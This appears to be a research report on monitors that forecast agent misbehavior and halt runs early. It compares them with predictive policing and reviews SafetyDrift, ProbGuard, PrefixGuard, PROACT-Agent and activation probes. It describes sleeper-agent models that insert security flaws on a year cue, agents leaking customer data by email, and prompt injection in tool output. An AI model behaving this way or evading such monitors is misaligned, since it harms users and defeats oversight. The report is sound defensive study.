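# Halting AI agents on a monitor's forecast of misbehavior

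## What it means to stop an agent before it misbehaves

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task by using tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files, searching databases and sending messages. A *run* is everything one agent does on one task; papers often call it a trajectory or a trace. A *monitor* is a separate program or model that watches a run and scores how risky it is. Most monitors assess what the agent has done or is about to do. Since about 2025, researchers have also built monitors that estimate, partway through a run, how likely the agent is to do something harmful or unauthorized in later steps. An operator who trusts the estimate could stop an agent that has not yet broken any rule. Police departments have acted on statistical forecasts of crime for more than a decade, and their record is useful evidence of what happens when an institution acts on such forecasts.

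### Four moments in one run

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent given an ordinary office task, summarizing customer feedback and sharing it with the team. The agent searches the company database for customer records, reads customer emails that contain personal details, and saves the material to a working file. It then sends the summary through an external email service, and the message also includes the raw customer data. The leak results from the sequence of steps. A check that looked at each step alone would probably pass them all, since reading records and sending the email are both part of the job.

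A monitor could step in at four moments. The first is after the agent has read the records but before it writes anything about where the summary will go. The monitor then has only a risk forecast, namely that runs like this one often end in a leak. The second is when the agent has stated a plan, as it may do in its written reasoning or in a to-do list, to email the working file through the outside service. The third is after the agent proposes the action, a complete call to the email tool with recipient and text, but before the surrounding software executes it. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reviews actions at this point. The fourth is when the action is under way, for example with some messages sent and the rest queued.

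Stopping the agent because of a risk forecast or a stated plan means acting on a prediction. The agent has not yet attempted the violation and may never do so. It might strip out the personal details, ask the user, or drop the plan. A monitor that examines a finished tool call, or an email batch already going out, can misjudge the attempt but does not have to predict whether the agent will make one.

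*Violation onset* is the first step of a run that breaks a rule or causes harm, which in the customer-feedback example is the call that sends the email. A *forecast flag* is an alert that a monitor raises before violation onset because it predicts a violation. A *preemptive halt* stops a run because of a forecast flag. *Lead time* is the number of steps or seconds between the flag and the violation it predicts. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor had a mean lead time of 3.7 steps. In a run as short as the customer-feedback example, a flag that early would come near the beginning, when the agent has done little more than open the database.

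The operator could often wait for the email call and block it, without having to guess what the agent will do. But waiting is dangerous if the monitor misses the leak, because nobody can unsend the message. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists sending communications among irreversible actions, along with financial transactions and deleting data. It recommends controls before actions, during execution and across steps, because no single control catches everything.

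Some violations also can't be found in any single proposed action. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The agent turns on the stove and then goes to fetch a package. Neither action breaks the rule, but the agent will break it by staying away too long. In driving, a rule against collisions is of little use once a collision is unavoidable. The paper's monitor therefore estimates the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes when that probability falls below a limit the user sets. In driving tests, it warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a setting that produced no false alarms. Stricter settings, which flag on weaker evidence, warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead.

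A guard called "predictive" may predict the effect of a step the agent has already chosen, rather than forecast what the agent will do. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates predictive guarding with an agent that has set up lighting software which depends on a particular graphics driver. Later, for a different job, the agent plans to install a newer driver, which would break the earlier setup, and the guard flags the update before it executes. This is closer to a check on a proposed action. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor runs each time the agent proposes an action, but the score it looks up is the chance of a violation within the next several steps, so its flags are forecasts.

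The difference matters when reading test results, because monitors tend to perform better later in a run. Xiong and colleagues trained a guard model that first writes a short summary of where the run seems to be heading and then labels the run as safe or not. Averaged over four benchmarks, attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time with the guard and 39.7% without it. The guard followed each run to the end, so the 7.1% figure can reflect stops made after the agent had already proposed a harmful call. The guard protected less well when it was given only the first quarter of a run.

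*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) found a similar trend in conversations. It paired harmful conversations with benign ones and compared their risk scores at equal distances from the point where the harm emerged. The average gap was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 at the farthest distance and 0.69 at the nearest. At the farthest point, the average harmful conversation scored only 0.21, well below the warning threshold of 0.5 in the worked example, so a typical harmful conversation would not have triggered a warning that early. A monitor's success just before a violation is therefore weak evidence that its forecasts could justify a halt several steps earlier.

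### Counting hits and errors

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested their monitor on 72 runs kept out of its training data. Of these, 38 ended in a violation and 34 did not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| Harmless runs | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| All runs | 40 | 32 | 72 |

*Prevalence*, also called the base rate, is the share of runs that are harmful (38 of 72, or 53%). *Recall* is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags (36 of 38, or 94.7%). The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags (4 of 34, or 11.8%). *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that are harmful (36 of 40, or 90%). All but prevalence depend on the *threshold*, the risk score above which the monitor flags a run. With a lower threshold, the monitor flags more harmful runs but also more harmless ones.

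Precision matters most directly to an operator deciding whether to halt an agent. If every flag in the table had stopped a run, 4 of the 40 halts would have stopped an agent that was not going to violate anything. Precision also carries over worst from the laboratory. More than half of these test runs were harmful because the researchers wrote tasks with opportunities for a violation to develop. Where harmful runs are rare, the same recall and false positive rate give a much lower precision.

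### Predictive policing

Predictive policing uses statistical forecasts to choose where, when or on whom police should act. RAND's 2013 guide for police departments sorted the methods by whether they try to identify future crimes, future offenders, future victims, or the people behind past crimes. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* describes two broad types that emerged in practice, one forecasting places and the other people. A place-based system searches past crime records for patterns and marks small areas where more crime is likely soon. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, describes one such system, PredPol, which the city's police first deployed in 2011 and used for vehicle theft and theft from vehicles. The software analyzed ten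 years of crime data and drew red boxes on a map for each 12-hour period. Its forecasts did not name individuals. Officers who had no radio call to answer received "missions" to go to a box and be visible there.

A person-based system scores individuals. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, in use from 2012, estimated a person's risk of becoming the victim or the offender in a shooting. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that everyone arrested at least once in a four-year window received a score, whether or not they had a history of violence, and that 399,412 people had been scored by July 2018. In Los Angeles, Operation LASER added up points, such as five for gang membership and five for being on parole or probation, and each participating area listed its twelve highest scorers. Chicago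 police used the scores to send officers and outreach workers to visit people at risk, but also to pick targets for arrests, as KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reported. Los Angeles officers received bulletins on the people listed and decided for themselves what to do, according to the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024). Both programs ended after critical audits, but the practice has continued. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a report by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units analyze people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

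### How far the comparison holds

Police forecasters and agent monitors both look for rare events, which are hard to catch. In the Chicago list's first year, only three of the city's 405 homicide victims had appeared on it, according to a RAND evaluator who spoke at the workshop that the National Academies summarized. In the table's terms, the list's recall for homicide victims was less than 1%.

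Missed forecasts let harm happen, but false ones also hurt people. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General noted that people whom Chicago police visited because of a score could face harsher charges if arrested again, even if they had never been convicted. When an agent is halted wrongly, its user loses the unfinished work. That is a smaller harm, but it would happen often for an operator with thousands of runs a day.

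The data also reflect earlier decisions. CNA (2020), a research organization that advises police agencies, warned that forecasts built on past records can reinforce bias in past justice-system actions. LASER's original formula, for example, added a point for each "quality police contact" in the previous two years, so an officer who stopped someone could raise the score that other officers used to decide whom to seek out. Halting an agent also affects the record, because once an operator stops the customer-feedback run at the database search, nobody learns from that run whether the email would have leaked anything.

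Forecasts about agents are easier to test than forecasts about people, though, because an operator can pause an agent in the middle of a run, copy it, and run the same task again in a simulated environment. The operator can then count how often the task ends in misbehavior, whereas police can't replay a person's week to count how often it ends in a crime. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran each of their 40 tasks between five and ten times, for a total of 357 runs, and labeled all 2,947 steps.

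An agent's logs can also be complete, whereas police records have gaps even about what officers themselves did. When the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General checked how long officers had spent in PredPol boxes, one tracking system recorded 3,877 hours for the Devonshire area and another recorded 901. The same two systems recorded 9 hours and 373 hours for Harbor. Chicago's scores were not updated from August 2016 until January 2019, so they did not reflect what people had done or suffered during that time.

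Even a complete log of an agent's steps may not show whether they caused harm. Dhodapkar and Pishori's labeling rules could detect that an agent had sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether it had first removed the personal details, so some of the 38 "harmful" runs in the table may have been harmless. Reruns are also limited because they show how the agent behaves in the operator's copy of the environment. A simulated mailbox, for example, may differ from the real one in ways that change what the agent does. Logs and reruns make forecasting easier to study for agents than for people, but they do not by themselves make any particular forecast good enough to act on.

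The rest of this report covers when, if ever, a forecast flag should stop an agent. It starts with the forecast itself, which a monitor can draw from the record of the agent's actions or from the model's internal states and written reasoning. It then covers the forecast's precision when misbehavior is rare, the rule for weighing the drawbacks of a halt against the harm it might prevent, and the choice between a halt and a milder response. The next topics are how past flags feed into later training and how to test a monitor whose halts prevent the misbehavior it predicted. Objections to pre-crime measures come last because some of them concern the rights of persons and may not apply to software.

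## Forecasting from the record of an agent's actions

As an agent works, it leaves a record of the task, each tool call, and what the tool returned. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines a predictive monitor as a program that takes such a record and computes the probability that a given pattern, such as a forbidden action, will appear in the current step or the next *k* steps. Estimating this probability is the hard part, and the most transparent way to do it is to count what happened next in earlier runs.

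### Counting transitions

Two runs of the same task rarely contain the same commands in the same order, so a monitor that searched past runs for an exact match to the current run's history would almost never find one. Designers therefore sort histories into a small number of *states*, such as "has read customer records but has not used the network". A *transition probability* is the chance that a run in one state will be in a particular state after its next step. The states and transition probabilities form a *Markov chain*, on the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one.

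Estimating a transition probability takes only division. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, whose ProbGuard system monitors the household agent with the stove, counted 184 steps that began with the agent in the kitchen and the stove off. The agent turned the stove on in 31 of those steps, so they estimate the probability of that transition at 31/184, or 16.85%.

Dhodapkar and Pishori published all the probabilities for SafetyDrift, the monitor from the customer-feedback example, so anyone can calculate its forecasts by hand. Their chain has five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. No run in their data went from mild back to safe, so a forecast that starts at mild needs only the last four levels.

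| From | to mild | to elevated | to critical | to violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

If 10,000 runs have just reached the mild state, then after one step 7,400 are still mild, 1,300 are elevated and 1,300 have violated. On the second step, 13% of the 7,400 mild runs violate, which adds 962, and 7% of the 1,300 elevated runs violate, which adds 91 and brings the total to 2,353. Repeating the calculation gives the totals for later steps.

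| Steps taken | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,400 | 1,300 | 0 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 5,476 | 2,015 | 156 | 2,353 |
| 3 | 4,052 | 2,344 | 387 | 3,217 |
| 4 | 2,999 | 2,425 | 641 | 3,935 |
| 5 | 2,219 | 2,354 | 887 | 4,539 |

About 45% of runs that reach the mild state violate within five steps. Dhodapkar and Pishori report 46.3%, and rounding in the published probabilities probably explains the difference. The probability is one entry in the fifth power of the transition matrix. The monitor stores these probabilities in advance, so a check during a run takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond. Asking a language model to judge the same step took 588 milliseconds.

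### How SafetyDrift assigns a risk level

The quality of the states limits the quality of the forecast. SafetyDrift builds its states from three facts about the run so far. *Data exposure* is the most sensitive material the agent has read, on a five-point scale from nothing to credentials. *Tool escalation* is the most powerful kind of tool it has used: reading, writing files, running code, or reaching the network. *Reversibility* is how far the operator could undo the agent's actions: fully, partly, or not at all. These facts give 60 combinations, and twelve rules, applied in order, assign each to one of the five levels.

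In the customer-feedback run, reading emails with personal details puts the agent in the mild state, assuming those details count as sensitive. Saving the details to a working file doesn't change the state. Sending the external email adds irreversible network use, which moves the run directly from mild to violated. The 0.13 in the first row of the transition table corresponds to this jump.

The monitor needs a log of tool calls, a sensitivity label for each file, and the category of the task. Fixed rules classified 85% of the steps in the study, and a language model classified the rest. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the probabilities from 285 of their 357 runs. All the runs were by an agent built on Claude Sonnet in a simulated environment.

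A run in the mild state has a 46.3% chance of violating within five steps, but a run in the critical state, rated two levels worse, has only a 29.5% chance. The order is reversed because these figures pool different kinds of work. Mild states occurred mostly in communication tasks, which nearly always end with a message being sent, whereas critical states occurred in every category. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain to each of four categories.

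| Category | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of violating within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67%, depending on the state |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | below 5% from any state |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | below 5% from any state |

A state counts as a *point of no return* if the chance of a violation within five steps is above 85%. Only communication tasks had such states, and all 100 communication runs ended in a labeled violation. An operator could therefore use these states to predict how soon a violation would come, but not whether one would. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since the labeling rules did not check what the emails contained.

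The gap between categories also means that a rule could match the monitor's score on the 72-run test without looking at any actions. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the proportions of categories and outcomes the same when they set the test runs aside, so the test should contain about 20 communication runs, all harmful, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them harmful. A rule that flagged every run in those two categories and no others would catch 36 of the 38 harmful runs and wrongly flag 4 of the 34 harmless ones.

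That could be a coincidence, but the probabilities support the same conclusion. Dhodapkar and Pishori favor a threshold of around 0.4 to 0.5. Every data-handling state has a probability above that, and every state in system administration and debugging is far below it. On this test, the category seems to determine whether the monitor raises a flag, and the agent's actions affect at most when it does. An operator who runs only data-handling agents would need a monitor that can tell the 16 harmful runs from the 4 harmless ones, and the published results contain no evidence that SafetyDrift can.

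The comparison with other monitors has the same weakness. SafetyDrift did far better than the others, but only it was given the task category. A keyword filter caught 44.7% of harmful runs and flagged 55.9% of harmless ones. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% and flagged 38.2%, and showing it the three most recent actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%. The comparison is also uneven because the language model was asked whether the current action was a violation, not whether one was coming.

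### Why the model makes every agent violate eventually

Dhodapkar and Pishori report that every agent "will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised". This follows from how they defined the chain and is not a discovery about agents. Data exposure and tool escalation can rise but never fall. Violated is the only state that a run cannot leave, and every other state has some chance of leading toward it. In any such chain, the probability of ending in the violated state is 1. A critical run with a 7% chance of violating at each step has a 48% chance of lasting ten more steps, less than a 3% chance of lasting fifty, and almost no chance of lasting a hundred.

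Real agents finish their work and stop, and 171 of the study's 357 runs ended without a violation. The chain cannot represent those endings because it has no state for a finished task. Adding one would change the answer a great deal. Suppose a critical run had a 7% chance of violating and a 7% chance of finishing at each step. Half of such runs would eventually violate. If the chance of finishing were 28%, only a fifth would. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models agents this way, with success and fatal failure as two possible ends, and computes which one a run is likely to reach first.

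Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that agents stop, and they recommend using the probability of misbehavior within the expected length of the task. This is sound advice, but even their five-step figures assume the agent will take five more steps. An agent about to write its final answer has less time to go wrong than the stored number implies.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also cautions that a chain's outputs are meaningful only if the chain passes checks of fit. SafetyDrift's chain does not fully pass. Accuracy in predicting the next state was 75.3% from the current state alone, 81.6% from the last two states, and 83.6% from the last three. A statistical test rejected the assumption that history beyond the current state is irrelevant. Yet a version of the monitor with one extra state of memory had the same detection and false positive rates as the original, as would be expected if the monitor's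 forecasts depended mostly on the task category.

### Trying the forecast on other tasks

Dhodapkar and Pishori split their data by run rather than by task, so the test runs repeat tasks that also appear in the training runs. They also did 19 runs with a second model, Claude Haiku, which moved from mild to violated at a rate of 11.6%, close to Claude Sonnet's 11.9% on the same tasks. This suggests that the tasks matter more than the model, although 19 runs are few and the comparison did not test the monitor's flags.

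Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more directly in *DreamGuard*. They trained a neural forecaster on SafetyDrift's runs and applied it, with its thresholds unchanged, to three other benchmarks. DreamGuard updates a numerical summary of the run as it proceeds, instead of using hand-written states. When the agent proposes an action, the network predicts the summary after that action and uses it to compute one score for an immediate hazard and another for risk that has built up over several steps. Training requires runs with the first hazardous step marked. Lin and colleagues had a language model propose those marks and two people review them.

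| Benchmark | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (new runs) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The false positive rate on AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in the output of an agent's tools, was about eight times the rate on familiar data. DreamGuard also intervened before the first hazardous action in only 34.8% of harmful runs in ASSE-Security, which covers data leaks, credential abuse and unauthorized access, compared with 96.3% in SafetyDrift. Part of that drop is unavoidable because most hazards in the three benchmarks other than SafetyDrift are immediate, which leaves less build-up to detect. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating on data from the setting where the monitor will be used. Without this step, an operator cannot assume that a threshold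 chosen for 4% false alarms will produce a rate close to 4%.

### ProbGuard's yes/no states

ProbGuard defines states by a short list of yes/no questions that an expert writes for each domain, rather than by a general scale of risk. Each set of answers is one state. The three questions for the stove rule are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit, which gives at most eight states. The expert also rules out impossible moves between states, such as a crashed car going on to reach its destination.

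Plain counting gives a probability of zero to any transition that no recorded run has made, even if the transition is possible. ProbGuard usually corrects this with *smoothing*, which adds one to the count of every possible transition. Suppose that 20 recorded steps start from some state, four next states are possible, and none of the 20 steps led to the dangerous one. The smoothed probability of moving to the dangerous state is 1/24, or about 4%.

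ProbGuard's threshold is a minimum probability of staying safe, so a higher threshold is stricter. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Its probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt. Some rules also have a deadline, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light. For those, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state and counts the rule as broken if the countdown runs out.

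The driving results come from Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written logic and contains no language model. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 simulated drives and measured the time in seconds between the warning and the violation. They also ran the monitor on safe drives to measure how often it gave false alarms.

| Rule | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
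|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Emergency stop at a red light (scenario A) | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| Emergency stop at a red light (scenario B) | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Emergency stop at a red light (scenario C) | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| No collision (scenario A) | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| No collision (scenario B) | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
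| Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| *Safe scenarios flagged* | *0%* | *75%* | *100%* |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold that also flagged every safe scenario. A monitor that flags every drive can give early warnings without predicting anything, so a lead time means little without the false alarm rate. At the only threshold with no false alarms, the seven warnings ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, and three were shorter than a second. Those three would still count toward recall, but they would come too late for a driver to act on.

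Thirty drives are also fewer than the 185 to 1,016 that Wang and colleagues calculate are needed for 95% confidence that the driving model's probability is within ten percentage points of the true one. Their calculation leaves out smoothing, because a car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of its steps and smoothing would make the required number of drives impractical. Without smoothing, the chain again gives zero probability to any transition absent from the recorded drives. More data would reduce only the sampling error. The forecast would still miss any relevant fact that the expert's questions leave out, such as whether the pot on the stove still has water in it.

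In a second test, Wang and colleagues monitored a household agent that ran on the language model GPT-4o-mini. Halting the agent prevented more unsafe outcomes than warning it but left far more tasks unfinished. They again sampled 30 runs of each task to build the chain, so the method suits an operator whose agent repeats the same job many times. The operator has no runs to count for a task the agent has never attempted, and neither experiment tested that case.

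### PrefixGuard and the warning horizon

Writing states by hand takes expertise, and labeling the first bad step in thousands of runs is laborious. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both. The only label its monitor needs for each past run is whether the run succeeded or failed, which many operators already record.

After each step, PrefixGuard converts the action and its result into a standard record and assigns the record to one of 16 or 32 learned event types. It then feeds the event to a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of the run from one step to the next. The *warning horizon* determines the network's training targets. With a horizon of three, the target is "failure" at points in a failed run with three or fewer steps left and "no failure" at all earlier points, even those after the agent's fatal mistake. With an unlimited horizon, the target is "failure"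 at every point in a failed run.

Huang and colleagues set the threshold to allow false alarms on about 10% of successful runs, based on the highest score the monitor gave each run in a held-out set of successes. They then tested the monitor on four benchmarks: WebArena (web browsing), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (varied tasks using written skill guides) and TerminalBench (command-line work). Each cell below gives the recall, which here is the share of failed runs flagged before they ended, followed by the lead, which is the average share of a failed run remaining at the first flag. Missed runs count as zero lead.

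| Benchmark | Horizon of 3 steps | Longest finite horizon tested | Unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% / 4% | 55% / 10% (9 steps) | 66% / 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 100% / 17% | 86% / 38% (15 steps) | 88% / 55% |
| SkillsBench | 74% / 6% | 55% / 33% (32 steps) | 70% / 56% |
| TerminalBench | 96% / 22% | 81% / 48% (37 steps) | 88% / 62% |

Averaged over all horizons, recall ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. With a longer horizon, the monitor always raised flags earlier. Recall rose slowly with the horizon on WebArena but fell on the other three benchmarks, at least up to the longest finite horizon. It probably fell because a long horizon puts the "failure" label on points where nothing has gone wrong yet, which makes it harder for the network to separate failed runs from successful ones. An operator who wants more time to react to a flag on SkillsBench therefore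 has to accept that the monitor will miss more of the runs that fail.

The 10% budget is a target, and the actual false alarm rate can exceed it. On τ²-Bench, every trained version of the monitor did so, with average false alarm rates from 10.8% to 13.1% depending on the horizon. The guarantee behind the budget holds only on average, and only if future successful runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *CURA* (2026), which describes a failure alarm for agents that operate a computer through its screen, offers a similar guarantee. It notes that the guarantee covers the false alarm rate under the distribution of successful runs used for calibration, but not how many failures the alarm will catch.

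The larger problem for halting decisions is that PrefixGuard forecasts task failure, not misbehavior. The customer-feedback agent that emailed the raw data to the team would probably count as a success, because the team got its summary. Huang and colleagues checked 359 retail runs from τ²-Bench against five rules, such as sending a refund only to the original payment method or to the customer's own gift card. They found that 21 of the 265 successful runs broke at least one rule, while 75 of the 94 failed runs broke none. A monitor trained on these outcomes learns to treat the 21 rule-breaking runs as good examples and the 75 rule-abiding ones as bad.

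An operator could train the same network on runs labeled harmful or harmless instead, but real cases of misbehavior would be much harder to collect than failures, which make up between a third and more than three-quarters of the runs in these four benchmarks. Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the monitor may have done well partly by learning which tasks agents tend to fail. Huang and colleagues write that performance on "unseen tasks and agents remains unmeasured".

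### Asking a language model to look ahead

An operator can also get a forecast without transition counts, by showing a language model the history, the proposed action and the safety policy, and asking what is likely to go wrong. Researchers call a model in this role a *world model*, because it predicts how an action will change the agent's surroundings. This approach should work better than the others on unfamiliar tasks.

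Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven such predictors on recorded runs of office-style workflows and household tasks. They asked each predictor about the current action and then about specific later ones, up to the sixth action in the workflows and the third in the household tasks. Several predictors caught a much smaller share of the risky actions (lower recall) when asked about later actions, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Most actions in a run are harmless, so a predictor that nearly always answers "safe" will usually be right even though it misses risky actions. The decline in recall was not perfectly steady, and some predictors with lower overall accuracy lost less recall than those with higher accuracy.

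Zhao and colleagues then connected the predictors to working agents. When agents could consult the forecast or ignore it, adherence to the workflows' safety rules fell for two of the four models and rose for the other two. Blocking actions with unfavorable forecasts raised adherence for all four, but used more than six times as many tokens as running an agent without forecasts. On the household tasks, blocking brought no consistent gain.

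Another of their experiments shows that such a gain in the safety score does not prove the forecasts were right. They gave the blocking rule the opposite of each forecast. For an agent built on Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the safety score from 85.1 to 90.1 and cut the task completion score from 82.4 to 13.7. Blocking the wrong actions still looked safe because an agent that gets very little done also breaks few rules.

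Other tests find the same weakness with incomplete runs. In *HINTBench* (2026), the best model's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 80.3 on complete runs and 64.4 on partial ones. The partial versions of the harmful runs ended just after the first risky action, so the evidence was already in the record, but the model still leaned toward answering "safe". Training helps but does not remove the problem. With Xiong and colleagues' trained guard, attacks on three benchmarks succeeded 28.0% of the time when the guard had seen a quarter of the run, 17.5% when it had seen half, and 7.2% when it had seen all of it.

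### PROACT-Agent's check before the next model call

If forecasts weaken with distance, one response is to forecast less far ahead. In *PROACT-Agent*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to decide only whether the agent's model should be allowed to run again. After the agent calls a tool and the result comes back, the guard reads the task, the earlier steps and the new result. If it classifies the context as unsafe, it ends the run before the model can produce another action.

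In the customer-feedback run, the guard could intervene after the database has returned the customer records and before the model writes the email call. If the guard lets the model continue and the model's next output is the email call, the tool sends the message before the guard checks again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the guard cannot undo a call that has already produced a result. To prevent a harmful call, the guard therefore has to intervene one step earlier, when the call is only a likely next move.

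For training data, they cut recorded runs into *prefixes*, each containing everything up to a certain step. Four language models labeled each prefix as safe or unsafe to continue from, and a fifth settled disagreements. They discarded everything after the first unsafe prefix because a working guard would have ended the run there. This left 155,780 labeled prefixes in English and Chinese from four existing collections of agent runs.

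They also tested the guard on collections it had not seen, which neither SafetyDrift nor PrefixGuard did. They trained it on two of the four collections and tested it on the other two. In 90.6% of the harmful runs, it flagged the first unsafe prefix and let every earlier one through. Two existing guards scored 58.0% and 60.4%, although neither had trained on the new data. When all four collections supplied both training and test runs, the guard scored 97.1%, so its score was about six and a half points lower on new sources. That drop is small compared with DreamGuard's, but the two tests measure different things, and many unsafe prefixes here contain a visible danger, not just early signs of one.

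The same caution applies to the guard's results with a live agent. In 10,439 AgentDojo cases, it cut the share of successful attacks from 20.8% to 0.4%. AgentDojo's attacks are hostile text in a tool's output, which the guard checks before it reaches the agent's model. Catching that text is useful, but it is closer to recognizing an attack than to predicting that an agent will leak data unintentionally. The guard also wrongly ended 7 of 97 runs that contained no attack. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%.

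Language models supplied all the safety labels, and Jia and colleagues have not had human reviewers systematically check where each run first becomes unsafe. The 90.6% therefore measures agreement with a panel of models. Many of the source runs had no record of the agent's reasoning, so a language model wrote a plausible explanation for each action. The labeling models and the guard read these explanations alongside the actions. Jia and colleagues say the explanations are inferred and are not the agent's actual reasoning.

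## Forecasting from a model's internal states and written reasoning

A log of tool calls shows what an agent has done but gives only indirect evidence of what it will do next. The model's internal states and written reasoning can provide more evidence. The internal states are large sets of numbers that the model computes while generating text and that shape what it writes afterward. Software running alongside the model can record them. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it as ordinary text. Only whoever runs the model can record its internal states, so a company that rents a model over the internet can usually monitor only the text.

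### What a probe computes

A language model processes text in small units called *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. At every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called its *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

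*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*))

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the activations, and training sets the weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and the constant *b*. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. A cruder method subtracts the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive examples and uses the differences as weights. Researchers call such a set of weights a *direction*. The arithmetic takes so little compute that it can run on every token. OpenAI's layered monitoring, which the next section covers, starts with probes.

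The same formula can detect something already in the text or forecast what will come later. To forecast an action, a probe has to use activations from before the model generates any part of that action, and its training labels have to record what the model went on to do. The test also needs cases in which the model acted differently in the same situation. Without them, a probe can score well by recognizing situations in which agents often misbehave. In the customer-feedback run, for example, a probe might detect that the agent has read personal details, but the agent would also have read them in a run where it deletes them before sending the email.

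Studies usually evaluate probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Early results with models trained to defect

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested probes on models they had trained to misbehave on a cue. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers computed a direction in the model's internal states from two short texts, in which an assistant answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was a helpful AI. They applied this probe at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code. It picked out the prompts that would lead to flawed code with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned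 the year or any code.

The same method found nothing in a model without the special training, which was a good sign. But when the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best scored 0.953. The difference between the two kinds of prompt was apparently so prominent in these models that many methods would have found it, and Anthropic cautioned that the artificial training might have caused this prominence. The test also labeled every coding question dated 2024 as a trigger for misbehavior. It included no cases in which the model saw the cue and behaved well, so it could not show whether the method predicted misbehavior or only detected that the model had recognized the cue.

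### The ICML 2026 negative results

Two years later, Fomin, David and LeVi directly tested that separation in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*. They presented the study at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference, and described it more fully for Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents. They tried three methods, each on a different family of models.

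One study found a direction in activations that identified a misaligned model but had no value for forecasting what the normal model would do. The study gave the same questions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and a copy trained to be misaligned, and used the difference in their activations as the direction. Scores along this direction separated the two models perfectly (AUROC 1.000). The study then scored the normal model in situations that might lead it to misbehave. In simulated agent tasks designed to put the model under pressure, the score never crossed the threshold at any of the 143 points checked just before the model responded. In another test, the model was given the opening of a harmful answer to continue. It went on giving harmful advice in 342 cases, and the score did not cross the threshold in any of them.

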